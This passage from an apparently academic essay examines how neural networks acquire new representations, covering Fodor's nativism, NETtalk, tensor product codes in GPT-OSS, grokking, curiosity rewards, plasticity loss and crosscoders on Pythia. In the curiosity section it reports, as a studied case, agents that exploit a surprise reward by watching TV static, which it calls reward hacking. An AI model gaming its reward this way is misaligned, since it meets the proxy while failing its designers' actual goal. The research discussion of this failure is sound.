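Fodor also had an argument specifically about neural networks. Researchers often describe a network's representations as distributed, meaning that a pattern of activity across many units, rather than any single unit, stands for something. In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea presents Fodor's response as a dilemma about what these representations are distributed over.

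A representation in a neural network could be made up of neurons or of further representations. If it is made up of neurons, the claim is only about implementation and adds nothing about concepts, because every theory of the mind needs some physical machinery to carry out the thinking. If it is made up of further representations, each hidden unit might stand for some tiny feature and the whole pattern for their combination. Fodor argued that networks would then only revive the old idea of building complex concepts out of simple ones, which he thought had already failed.

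### Learning without hypotheses

Some critics reject the argument's conclusion directly. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared our brains for carburettors. He was surely right, but, as Laurence and Margolis point out, this doesn't show which step of the argument is false. Others note that people learn to swing a golf club without testing hypotheses. That is also true, but it doesn't explain how anyone could learn a concept that way.

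Laurence and Margolis try to provide the explanation, using Fodor's own theory of meaning. According to that theory, a mental symbol means *dog* if dogs cause it to occur, and if anything else that causes it, such as a large cat on a dark night, does so only because dogs do. A person can have the symbol without a definition, but something in her head, which Laurence and Margolis call a sustaining mechanism, must keep it connected to dogs.

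A child could learn a primitive concept from experience. She sees a dog, creates a new symbol, and stores information about the animal's shape, movements and sounds. She also assumes that real members of a kind share some hidden nature, so she will stop applying the symbol to a toy she had mistaken for a dog. The stored information connects the symbol to dogs but isn't part of its meaning, so the concept is primitive even though she learned it.

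This account contradicts step 4, but it relies on a disputed theory of meaning, and Laurence and Margolis offer it only as a sketch. The child also starts with a lot, including a tendency to sort objects by shape. Fodor eventually agreed that such processes don't involve hypothesis testing, but according to Shea he still attributed their results to innate constraints.

Weiskopf's *The origins of concepts* describes a different process, called coining. A child who watches her father shave can think about the kind of thing Daddy uses on his face every morning. If she decides this kind of thing is worth keeping track of, she can coin a new symbol, RAZOR, for whatever the description picks out. She doesn't infer the symbol, because inference only leads to concepts she already has. Weiskopf counts coining as learning because it is a psychological process that responds to evidence and produces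 a lasting improvement in what she can do. Taking a pill that rewired her brain to know Latin would not count as learning.

Weiskopf argues that the child has done more than give a short name to something she could already describe, because the name and the description stand for different properties. If her father grew a beard and combed it every morning, the description would pick out combs, but RAZOR would still mean razors. This seems right to me, but coining requires a child who can already think about kinds, faces and mornings. Coining therefore explains how a rich stock of concepts can grow, but not how a system with no representations could get its first.

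### From information to representation in NETtalk

A network with random weights is a better test, because nothing inside it represents anything yet. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994) reviews an argument the philosopher Andy Clark based on such networks, which contrasts two kinds of change. In weak representational change, a system forms new combinations of a fixed set of concepts it was built with, such as "green and square, or round and not yellow". Strong representational change occurs when learning transforms what the system can represent. Clark's clearest examples of strong change are networks that start from random weights, since they have no initial vocabulary to limit them.

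Stich agreed that random weights are not a vocabulary, but complained that Clark never explained what he meant by "representation". This leaves open which parts of a trained network represent something and what they represent. It is also unclear when hidden activity, which changes gradually during training, begins to represent anything, and what would count as representing something incorrectly.

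Shea answers most of these questions with NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg built in 1987 to convert English text into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. Before training, activity in its hidden layer correlated with many features of the text, as activity in any network does, but it formed no relevant groups. After training, which corrected the network whenever it produced the wrong phoneme, the hidden patterns fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants. This division helped the network produce the right phonemes, although the training did not specify it.

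To decide whether these groups represent vowels and consonants, Shea applies two theories of meaning:

- **Fodor's theory.** The vowel patterns also correlate with certain letter shapes. But the network would not have developed that correlation if the patterns had not correlated with vowels, so they mean *vowel*.
- **Shea's own theory, infotel semantics.** Out of everything a state correlates with, it represents the condition that explains why training made the system work. Here, keeping track of vowels and consonants helps the later part of the network choose phonemes.

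Both theories imply that the hidden layer represented nothing relevant before training and represented vowels and consonants after it. They also allow for mistakes, since the network would be misrepresenting a consonant if it produced a vowel pattern in response to the "y" in "yes". Neither identifies when representation began, so that part of Stich's question remains open.

Correlations, errors and changes in weights explain how the groups in NETtalk formed. The network never infers *vowel* from the meanings of its other states. Its input units represent letters, but they only help cause the new representation, and *vowel* is not defined in terms of them. Fodor assumed that any psychological account of a new representation must show how it follows sensibly from the contents of old ones. Shea calls this the assumption of explanation-by-content and uses NETtalk as a counterexample.

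It also offers a way out of the dilemma. NETtalk's representations are distributed over units that carry information but need not represent anything themselves, so the representations are not built from older ones. The units are also more than hardware, because the explanation of what the network learned depends on the information they carry.

Fodor might reply that this makes training no better than a bump on the head, which could also cause a new concept. Shea answers with the example of an infant who learns to recognise a man called John. The infant needs to see John himself, because it learns by picking up what different views of his face have in common. NETtalk's division likewise reflects regularities in English, whereas a bump on the head has no such connection with the concept it produces.

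The evidence that NETtalk uses the distinction is weaker than the evidence that the Othello network uses its board, because Shea cites no experiment that pushed a hidden pattern from one group into the other and checked whether the phonemes changed accordingly. A defender of Fodor could also argue that the network had the means to express *vowel* from the start, since the programmers supplied the code for phonemes and *vowel* is equivalent to a long list of phonemes joined by "or". But training did not assemble any such list, and no hidden state represented vowels before training.

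Another gap is that NETtalk learned a new representation, whereas Fodor's argument was about concepts. Shea deliberately treats the two together, but concepts in Fodor's sense have to combine into thoughts, so that someone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. NETtalk did not combine its representations of vowels in this way.

### Parts and roles in learned vectors

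Larger networks do handle such combinations, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) examines how. A layer's activity is a vector, or list of numbers. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding together a vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. The network therefore needs some way to record each word's role in the sentence.

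One solution is a tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed long before today's language models. It pairs each element, or filler, with a role, such as *cats* with *subject*. Fillers and roles have their own vectors. Multiplying every number in a filler's vector by every number in its role's vector gives a grid, and adding up the grids for all the pairs gives a code for the whole sentence:

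*v* = *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *f*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the vectors for each filler and its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and *W* and *b* reshape the total into a single vector.

McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER to test whether a network's vectors have this form. They fit the formula to a trained network's vectors, replace the vectors with the formula's output, and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answers. They first trained ten small networks to reverse lists of letters. When the formula's roles combined a letter's position from the left and from the right, the substitution preserved at least 99.98% accuracy in all ten. A formula that ignored position did badly, but one worked well when the task was to sort letters alphabetically, where their original order didn't matter.

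They then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on problems in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. Replacing its vectors for the input at every layer lowered accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points on average. They also edited individual parts of the vectors. Given −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the code for 3 in its position and added the code for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. In a sentence about economists who stopped some polite tourists, they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists. Across 31 types of edit, the model responded as predicted 90.3% of the time.

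The model might still have stored *cats as subject* and *cats as object* as two unrelated items. To check, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings while fitting the formula, then tested it on them. If the network had no common scheme for pairing, the formula could do no better than chance at matching three unfamiliar fillers to their positions, which is one in six. It did much better than that for nearly all the networks, but not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

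The networks in these results have representations made of other representations, which seems to put them on the second horn of Fodor's dilemma. That horn is a problem only if the parts had to exist beforehand, and here training produced both the vectors for fillers and roles and the ways of combining them. Nobody gave GPT-OSS a code for "adjective that describes the object". McCoy and colleagues conclude that symbolic structure can emerge in systems that don't start with symbols. The edits change every number in a vector, so the parts are not individual units, which fits Shea's distinction between units and representations.

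The results don't show that networks merely implement a symbol system, either. McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct complicated sentences from the vector for the full stop at the end. The decoder reconstructed 71% of them exactly from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, but 96% when given the formula's version of the same vectors. They infer that the model approximates a symbolic code and that the formula produces a cleaner version of it.

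DISCOVER depends on researchers proposing the roles, so it is better at confirming familiar structure than finding new structure. It also examines networks that are already trained and doesn't explain how training produced the code. The researchers withheld pairings from the formula but not from the networks, so the test doesn't show that a network can handle a combination it has never seen. Earlier work suggests that this is often difficult, since networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object.

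### How much the learner already has

Fodor could accept all this and still insist that training did not increase what the network could express in principle. Likewise, writing a program in Python does not enable Python to express anything it could not express before. Rule and Piantadosi agree, but they think Fodor drew the wrong lesson, and they make three distinctions to show why.

One distinction is between what a mind could express with unlimited memory and time and what it can express with the memory and time it has. Some researchers argue that human minds are Turing-universal, meaning they can in principle carry out any computation. If so, learning a concept cannot add to what a mind could express in principle, so it must consist in something else. But learning can still extend what a mind with limited memory and time can express in practice. For example, a mind that can combine only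 five symbols at a time cannot directly express a concept that needs six. If it first divides the six into two groups of three and gives each group its own symbol, it can express the concept with two symbols.

The second distinction is between being made of concepts and being made of computations. Just as a text file is made of bits rather than smaller text files, CARBURETTOR may have no definition in terms of other concepts and still be built from simpler operations that are not concepts. So failing to define a concept in terms of others does not show that it is innate. Rule and Piantadosi prove less here than they might seem to, because being able to describe any computation as a combination of simple parts doesn't mean that the brain builds it that way. It is easier to accept that concepts are built from simpler operations in neural networks, since everything they compute is built from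 weights and units.

The third distinction replaces a yes-or-no question about having a concept with a matter of degree:

degree of possession of *c* = *T*(*c*) − *R*(*c*)

*T*(*c*) is the total information needed to specify the concept *c*, and *R*(*c*) is how much of that information the learner still has to get from outside. Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with word processors that can all produce *The Hobbit*, whose text contains roughly 587,000 bits of information. One has only a keyboard. The others have unlabelled buttons that insert sentences, chapters or the whole book, and the user must press them in the right order.

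| Word processor | Bits the user must supply | Bits already inside |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | almost none |
| A button for each of 4,850 sentences | about 52,400 | about 534,600 |
| A button for each of 19 chapters | about 57 | about 586,940 |
| One button for the whole book | almost none | about 587,000 |

(For the sentence buttons, Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316, but that figure uses natural logarithms. The equivalent in bits is about 52,400.)

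All four programs can express the same texts, yet it would be odd to say the first already contains *The Hobbit*. Fodor's argument treats them alike. The measure also allows for a concept to be harder to learn than its content alone would suggest, because the learner's existing habits mislead it. In that case, *R* is larger than *T*. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that relativity may be like this for people used to thinking of space and time as Newtonian.

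Nobody has measured *T* and *R* for a real concept, and a philosopher who thinks that we either have a concept or don't may feel that the formula addresses a different question. But tracking where information comes from is useful for neural networks. NETtalk's random initial weights contained no information about English pronunciation, so any the trained network had must have come from the examples and the corrections.

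### What survives

Fodor was right that no learner can go beyond the possibilities its design allows. No amount of training will teach exclusive-or to a network without a hidden layer, so in Rule and Piantadosi's terms *R* is infinite. Rule and Piantadosi claim Turing-universality for people and for certain classes of networks, but an ordinary network of fixed size that passes its input forward once is not universal, so their claim doesn't remove this limit.

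The learning rule can also limit what a system learns. Gradient descent sometimes got stuck on the exclusive-or problem even when the network had enough hidden units to represent the solution, so a learner may never reach a solution that it could express.

The fact that some setting of a network's weights would give it a concept doesn't mean the network already has that concept. With the right weights, a network with suitable hidden units can compute exclusive-or, but before training it may have no unit that computes anything like it. We could call this potential "possessing" the concept. Rule and Piantadosi report that the psychologist Susan Carey considers that usage "unproblematic, but empty", since nobody has ever denied that learners have the potential to learn what they go on to learn.

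Alan Turing addressed much the same puzzle in 1950, when he asked how a machine could learn if fixed rules determined everything it would ever do. He answered, in a passage Rule and Piantadosi quote, that the rules that change during learning are more modest ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". In a neural network, the learning rule stays fixed while the weights change, and the representations depend on both.

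## What sets off a change in representation

A network's representations may barely change for thousands of training steps and then change a great deal, even though the learning rule stays fixed. Three kinds of pressure can set off such a change. The first is error, because wrong answers lead to corrections. The second is a penalty on large weights, which can favour a way of producing the same correct answers with smaller weights. The third is curiosity, which applies to systems that choose their own experience and are rewarded for surprises or for learning something.

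### Error

In plain gradient descent, the size of every change depends on the error signals passed back from the output. The changes shrink as the errors do, and they should stop when the loss reaches zero.

A network can change faster when its errors are smaller. In the deep linear networks of Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, a pattern of strength 1 grows about 25 times faster when the network has learned half of it than when it has learned 1%, although the error is only half as large. So if errors drive the change, it should start slowly, speed up sharply, and then slow down as the loss approaches its minimum. In a language model, which has many concepts to learn at once, the pressure on a single concept can peak more than once, as Wang, Mallinar and colleagues found in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026).

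A network can get every answer right and still have a loss above zero. Networks that choose among several answers usually train on cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If that probability is 0.4 and every alternative gets less, the network is correct but its loss is 0.92. Raising the probability to 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.01. Training therefore keeps changing the network after it stops making mistakes, though much of that change may only make it more confident.

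### Cost

Many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Each weight *w* becomes

*w* − *η*(∂*L*/∂*w* + *λw*)

where *λ* sets the strength of the decay. While the network is making large errors, the first term in the brackets dominates. Once it has fitted its training data, that term becomes small and the decay matters more. If two sets of weights give the same answers on the training data, decay favours the smaller ones.

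This account therefore predicts that a network can keep reorganising its representations after it has mastered its training examples, as children sometimes do after mastering a skill, and that stronger weight decay will make this happen sooner. For linear models with weak decay, *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives a delay proportional to 1/(*ηλ*), where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is the weight decay, so doubling the decay halves the delay. The delay scaled the same way in networks learning modular addition.

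Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, 60 + 70 makes 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task, using weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of sudden late generalisation in 2022 and called it "grokking".

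### Adding with waves

Memorised answers are no help with a new pair, so the network must have found a general method. Nanda and colleagues worked out what it was. The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, so its coordinates are cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). To add two numbers, the network adds their angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

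cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

With *k* = 1, the number 60 is 60/113 of the way round the circle and 70 is 70/113. Adding these gives one full turn plus 17/113 of another, which is the position of 17, so the sum wraps around at 113 without a separate step.

For each possible answer *c*, the network then computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right. A single wave barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With *k* = 14, an answer that is too large by 8 still scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 make almost exactly one turn. The network combines five waves, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is too large by 8 scores only about 1.4.

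Nanda and colleagues checked this by editing the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. The network therefore uses the waves to produce its answers, which makes them representations in the strict sense.

### Progress before the jump

Knowing the five frequencies also let Nanda and colleagues go back and recalculate the loss at each stage of training, once on the training pairs with the five waves removed from the output, and once with only those waves left in.

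| Phase | Passes through the data | Training loss without the waves | Loss with only the waves | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the ordinary training loss was flat and the network still failed on new pairs, but removing the waves did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with a general method. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only during clean-up, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

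The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during clean-up, as the weight-penalty explanation predicts. Networks trained without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages memorising) did not generalise. However, both progress measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so they can be used to explain the jump afterwards but not to predict when it will happen.

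### What later work changed

Weight decay turned out to be unnecessary. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced the failures without it to rounding errors. Once every training answer is right, a network can reduce cross-entropy by scaling up all its output scores. This makes it more confident without changing any answer. Eventually the right answer's score is so far ahead that rounding removes the other scores from the calculation. In the usual 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than about one eight-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. The loss on that example then becomes exactly zero, and the useful part of the correction disappears.

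Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential function in the output with one that grows more slowly. Networks then generalised late on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. In another experiment, the researchers removed the part of each update that only scaled up the scores, and the long delay disappeared. Error correction alone can therefore make a network generalise, provided that rounding doesn't stop it. Much of the delay comes from updates that only increase confidence.

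Too much weight decay can prevent generalisation. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, studied a model with one weak feature that always reveals the right label and many noise features useful only for memorising. The weights on the noise features adjust quickly. The useful feature's influence depends on the product of two weights, so it follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as a pattern in a deep linear network, and it takes longer to rise when the feature is weaker. This produces late generalisation even without weight decay. But if the weight decay strength *λ* exceeds *εq*, where *ε* is the strength of the useful feature and *q* is roughly the share of the labels that noise can't explain, the useful feature's influence shrinks to zero. This fits with *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which reports that weight decay is the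 main control on late generalisation but works only within a narrow range.

The error account also needs correcting, because features can change while the training loss stays nearly constant. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 with a learning rule that takes steps of a fixed length, however small the gradient. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, each network's training loss varied by less than 8% and it got every training pair right, yet accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90%. A separate output layer, fitted to the hidden features using only the training pairs, reached 90% accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did, so the features had become useful well before the network's own output layer made good use of them. Change slows as the loss falls only if the learning rule ties step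 size to gradient size.

Late generalisation doesn't require a neural network. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues showed this in *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) using kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. In each round, they fitted a machine exactly to the training data, measured which directions in the input affected its output most, and stretched the inputs along those directions before fitting the next machine. On addition modulo 61, accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for the first eight rounds and then climbed to 100%. Training loss was zero in every round and there was no weight penalty, so neither training error nor an explicit penalty drove the change. The repeated stretching was enough to produce it, and had been building up a regular striped pattern in the features since the early rounds.

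The learning rule also affects how many units a network uses to carry out the same method. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 units in the first hidden layer on addition modulo 31. With backpropagation and Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's steps separately, the networks used the equivalent of about 154 of these units. When the researchers gave every unit an error signal of equal size, the number rose to 254. Both kinds of network added with waves, and their training losses were within a few per cent of each other.

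### Curiosity

Errors and penalties change a network's representations using whatever data it receives. An agent that learns from rewards by trial and error also affects its own data, because its actions determine what it observes next. Curiosity, a reward for actions that lead to informative observations, changes representations indirectly by providing new data for error correction.

A curious agent has a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. Let *e* be the distance between the prediction and what actually happens. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two rewards based on it in 1991, which Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write as follows:

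Surprise: *r* = *e*(*θ*ₜ)

Learning progress: *r* = *e*(*θ*ₜ) − *e*(*θ*ₜ₊₁)

Here *θ*ₜ is the world model before it learns from the observation and *θ*ₜ₊₁ is the model afterwards. Both errors are for the same observation.

Agents rewarded only for surprise can learn to score points in many games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with surprise as their only reward. In 75% of the Atari games, one version scored higher than an agent acting at random. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, losing brings back the original wall. The agent had seen that wall many times and could predict it well, so it earned more reward by staying alive. In games where the score had little to do with novelty, curious agents sometimes did worse than random ones.

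Surprise fails badly if the environment contains a source of pure noise, such as a television showing static. The world model can never learn to predict the next frame, so the agent can collect reward for ever by staring at the screen. The difference between the two rewards is clear from some made-up errors:

| What the agent observes | Error before learning | Error after learning | Surprise reward | Progress reward |
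|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A new corridor | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Static | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for surprise keeps watching the static, while one rewarded for learning progress explores the corridor and moves on once it has learned what is there.

A single before-and-after comparison is unreliable because the error on random frames fluctuates. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, added a second network that learns what error to expect from the previous version of the world model, and rewarded the agent when the current version's error was lower. They tested this on MountainCar, a simple driving task, and measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited. Adding an action that produced random observations cut the progress agent's coverage from 76.5% to 67.0%, while the coverage of an agent rewarded for surprise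 in learned features fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. Without the noise, four of the six rival methods explored more than the progress agent.

Bhaskara and Wang instead train a critic to estimate how much of the error at each point is unavoidable, and reward the agent only for error above that estimate. In a small grid world with some random transitions, their agent learned a more accurate world model than agents rewarded for surprise or for visiting rarely seen places.

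The grokking results suggest a weakness in rewarding an agent for progress. During circuit formation, features improved for thousands of passes while the loss stayed flat. If a world model went through a similar phase, measured progress would be close to zero and the agent might leave just before the loss fell. A critic might fail in the same way, because it learns from the error that remains after each update and could classify a plateau as noise.

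### Why change can stop

A network may also fail to change even when it still has plenty of error to correct. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. The network loses the ability to acquire new skills, which is different from forgetting the skills it already has.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on a long sequence of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell apart a new pair of image classes, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, or worse.

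The same thing happened to a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk, even when its surroundings stayed the same. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing every time. Inside the networks, weights had grown, units had become more alike, and many had become dormant, or almost never active. Backpropagation explains why dormancy tends to last. Many modern units output zero whenever their total input is negative, and the slope there is also zero. A unit stuck in that range receives no error signal, so backpropagation doesn't adjust its incoming weights.

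The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units while ordinary training continues. The program keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness:

*u* becomes 0.99*u* + 0.01 · |*h*| · Σ|*w*|

where *h* is the unit's activity and the *w*'s are its outgoing weights. Every so often, the program gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. New units are exempt for a while, since they would otherwise score zero and go straight out again. In one experiment with a layer of 512 units, this meant replacing about one unit every 200 updates. Continual backpropagation preserved plasticity throughout the image tasks. Weight decay also helped a lot, and for the walking robot Dohare and colleagues used a little of it alongside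 the replacements.

Language models have the problem too, though so far in a milder form. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting their word-embedding tables) on eight languages in rotation. At intervals they taught Vietnamese to a copy of each model and measured how quickly it learned. Every model eventually learned more slowly. The decline began later in larger models, but doubling the size delayed it by only about 77%. Mixing the languages from the start didn't prevent the decline in the three small models they tested this way.

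The cause of the slowdown remains unclear. In the model with 12 million weights, learning kept getting slower after the fifth rotation even though the share of dormant units did not rise. Idle units can also be useful. When Sager and colleagues switched their networks from addition to subtraction, the ones with many nearly unused units adapted about twice as fast, largely by recruiting those units. Whether an idle unit is useful probably depends on whether it can still respond to an error signal.

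*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks stay adaptable for longer when tasks change gradually. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) propose that overwriting old features and generalising late depend on the same kind of feature learning. They were able to restart this learning by making updates larger relative to the weights, which may partly explain why small weights help.

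### Causes and motives

A cause of a change is something that affects whether or how it happens. Researchers can test for causes by altering one thing and keeping the rest the same. By this standard, weight decay, rounding errors, the learning rule and error itself all cause changes in representation.

A motive, unlike other causes, is a goal that a system represents and that guides what it does. The modular addition network has no motive in this sense. Weight decay multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1, and the waves can form without the network representing the penalty, the loss or its accuracy on new pairs. Saying that the network "wanted" a more efficient solution describes the direction of the change but doesn't explain it.

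A curious agent comes closer to having a motive, since training organises its behaviour around a reward. But it might head for unexplored corridors only because training strengthened the actions that led to them in the past. The case for a motive would be stronger if the agent had an internal state that represented how much there is to learn in a place. If researchers raised that state for one corridor and the agent then went there, it would be reasonable to call the state a motive, at least in a modest, functional sense. Bhaskara and Wang's critic estimates something similar, but it helps to calculate the reward during training and doesn't choose the agent's next step.

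The designers wanted the agent to find informative experiences, and they rewarded prediction error as a stand-in. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes watching the television's static as reward hacking, because it maximises this reward without bringing any useful information. Rewards from outside goals, such as winning a game, can also differ from what designers want.

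## When concepts appear during language-model training

Nanda and colleagues could trace how the modular addition network developed its general method because they knew which five waves to look for. Researchers have no comparable list of features for a language model, which develops many thousands of them as it trains to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across billions of tokens. To find out when these features appear, researchers need checkpoints from throughout training and a way to recognise the same feature across them.

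Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints each. Training lasted 143,000 steps, with about 2 million tokens per step. The models are small by today's standards, so the step numbers below may not apply to larger ones.

### Following one feature across checkpoints

A crosscoder uses one list of features for all of a model's training checkpoints. If researchers instead fit a separate sparse autoencoder to each checkpoint, every checkpoint would get its own list, and the 500th feature in one list would be unrelated to the 500th in the next. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, ran the same text through 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, recorded the activity of one middle layer at each, and trained a crosscoder to reconstruct those recordings.

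For each token, an encoder combines the activity from all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths:

*f* = *σ*(Σ *E*ₜ*a*ₜ + *b*)

A separate decoder for each checkpoint then rebuilds that checkpoint's activity from the shared list:

*â*ₜ = *D*ₜ*f* + *c*ₜ

Here *a*ₜ is the activity at checkpoint *t* and *â*ₜ is its rebuilt version. *E*ₜ and *D*ₜ are grids of weights, *b* and *c*ₜ are constants, and *σ* sets weak values to zero. Each feature has its own column in *D*ₜ, called its decoder vector, which is the pattern of activity that the feature adds at that checkpoint.

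The length of a feature's decoder vector shows how strong the feature is at each checkpoint. Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 2 on the word "teachers". All the checkpoints share that number, so only the decoder vector can differ between them. If the vector's length is 0 at step 500, 0.4 at step 1,000 and 1 at step 5,000, the feature contributes 0, then 0.8, then 2. Training keeps the vector short at checkpoints where the feature is absent, because a longer one would add a pattern that isn't in the activity.

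Training also penalizes longer vectors. The crosscoder's loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the size of each feature's contribution, which is the feature's strength times the length of its decoder vector. If the penalty covered strength alone, training could reduce it without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every vector.

To check whether the length of a feature's decoder vector measures the feature's strength, Ge and colleagues trained probes at each checkpoint to predict when the feature was active. The probes made smaller errors where the vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.867. This supports using length as a measure of strength, but the probes' labels came from the crosscoder, so the test doesn't show that the crosscoder's features are the right way to divide up the network's activity.

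### The turn near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues studied two Pythia language models, one with 160 million weights and one with 6.9 billion. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random network before training, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, 0.7% of the way through training, some abruptly and some gradually. In the smaller model, most of these later features were present in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. That is close to the maximum of 66% for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because only 21 checkpoints come from that step or later.

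The newer features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000. A feature's decoder vector from before that point was typically almost at right angles to its vector afterwards, which is about what we would expect of two unrelated directions in a layer with hundreds of units. The directions then turned slowly, and at the end of training they still resembled those from just after the sharp change. Part of that change may be an artefact, because these features barely existed before step 1,000. Their early decoder vectors were therefore very short and may have been mostly noise.

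A method that ignores how a concept's direction turns during training can date the concept too late. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, fitted a sparse autoencoder only to the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 24 earlier ones. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the end. In between, the share fell by 31.8 percentage points and then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. Some concepts that seemed missing may have been present in directions the final checkpoint no longer used.

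The loss dropped steeply before step 1,000. Ge and colleagues found that during this period the model was mostly learning how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Its loss came close to the lowest value possible using these frequencies alone. The loss therefore fell fastest before most of the newer features formed, and to improve further, the model had to use more of the context.

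He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that the learning-rate warm-up, a gradual increase that lasted until step 1,430, may have affected when concepts appeared in Pythia. They trained a much smaller model with a warm-up half as long, and the features of its output layer peaked at the same time as before. They did not run the same test on hidden layers.

Simple features tended to peak earlier than complex ones. Ge and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single specific word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The correlation between complexity and peak time was 0.309. This is unlikely to be due to chance, but complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in peak time.

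Ge and colleagues also looked for three well-known kinds of feature in Pythia-6.9B. Previous-token features, which respond to a token according to the one before it, appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a repeated sequence, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that depend on the wider context. If "Marie Curie" has appeared in a text, for example, an induction feature responds when "Marie" comes up again and raises the probability of "Curie". It makes sense that previous-token features came first, because a network has to keep track of which token followed which before it can continue a repetition.

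Ge and colleagues tested whether the model used its features by estimating how much each one contributed to three simple tasks. One task was choosing the verb in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", where the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject. Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk" and where they end. Three of the later features were each the largest contributor at different points in training, so the network was replacing parts of its method as it learned. In all three tasks, removing a few dozen features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to recover it. By the strict definition, such groups of features are good candidates for representations, though the tasks were easy and the researchers edited the crosscoder's reconstruction of the model's activity.

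### From word pieces to word classes

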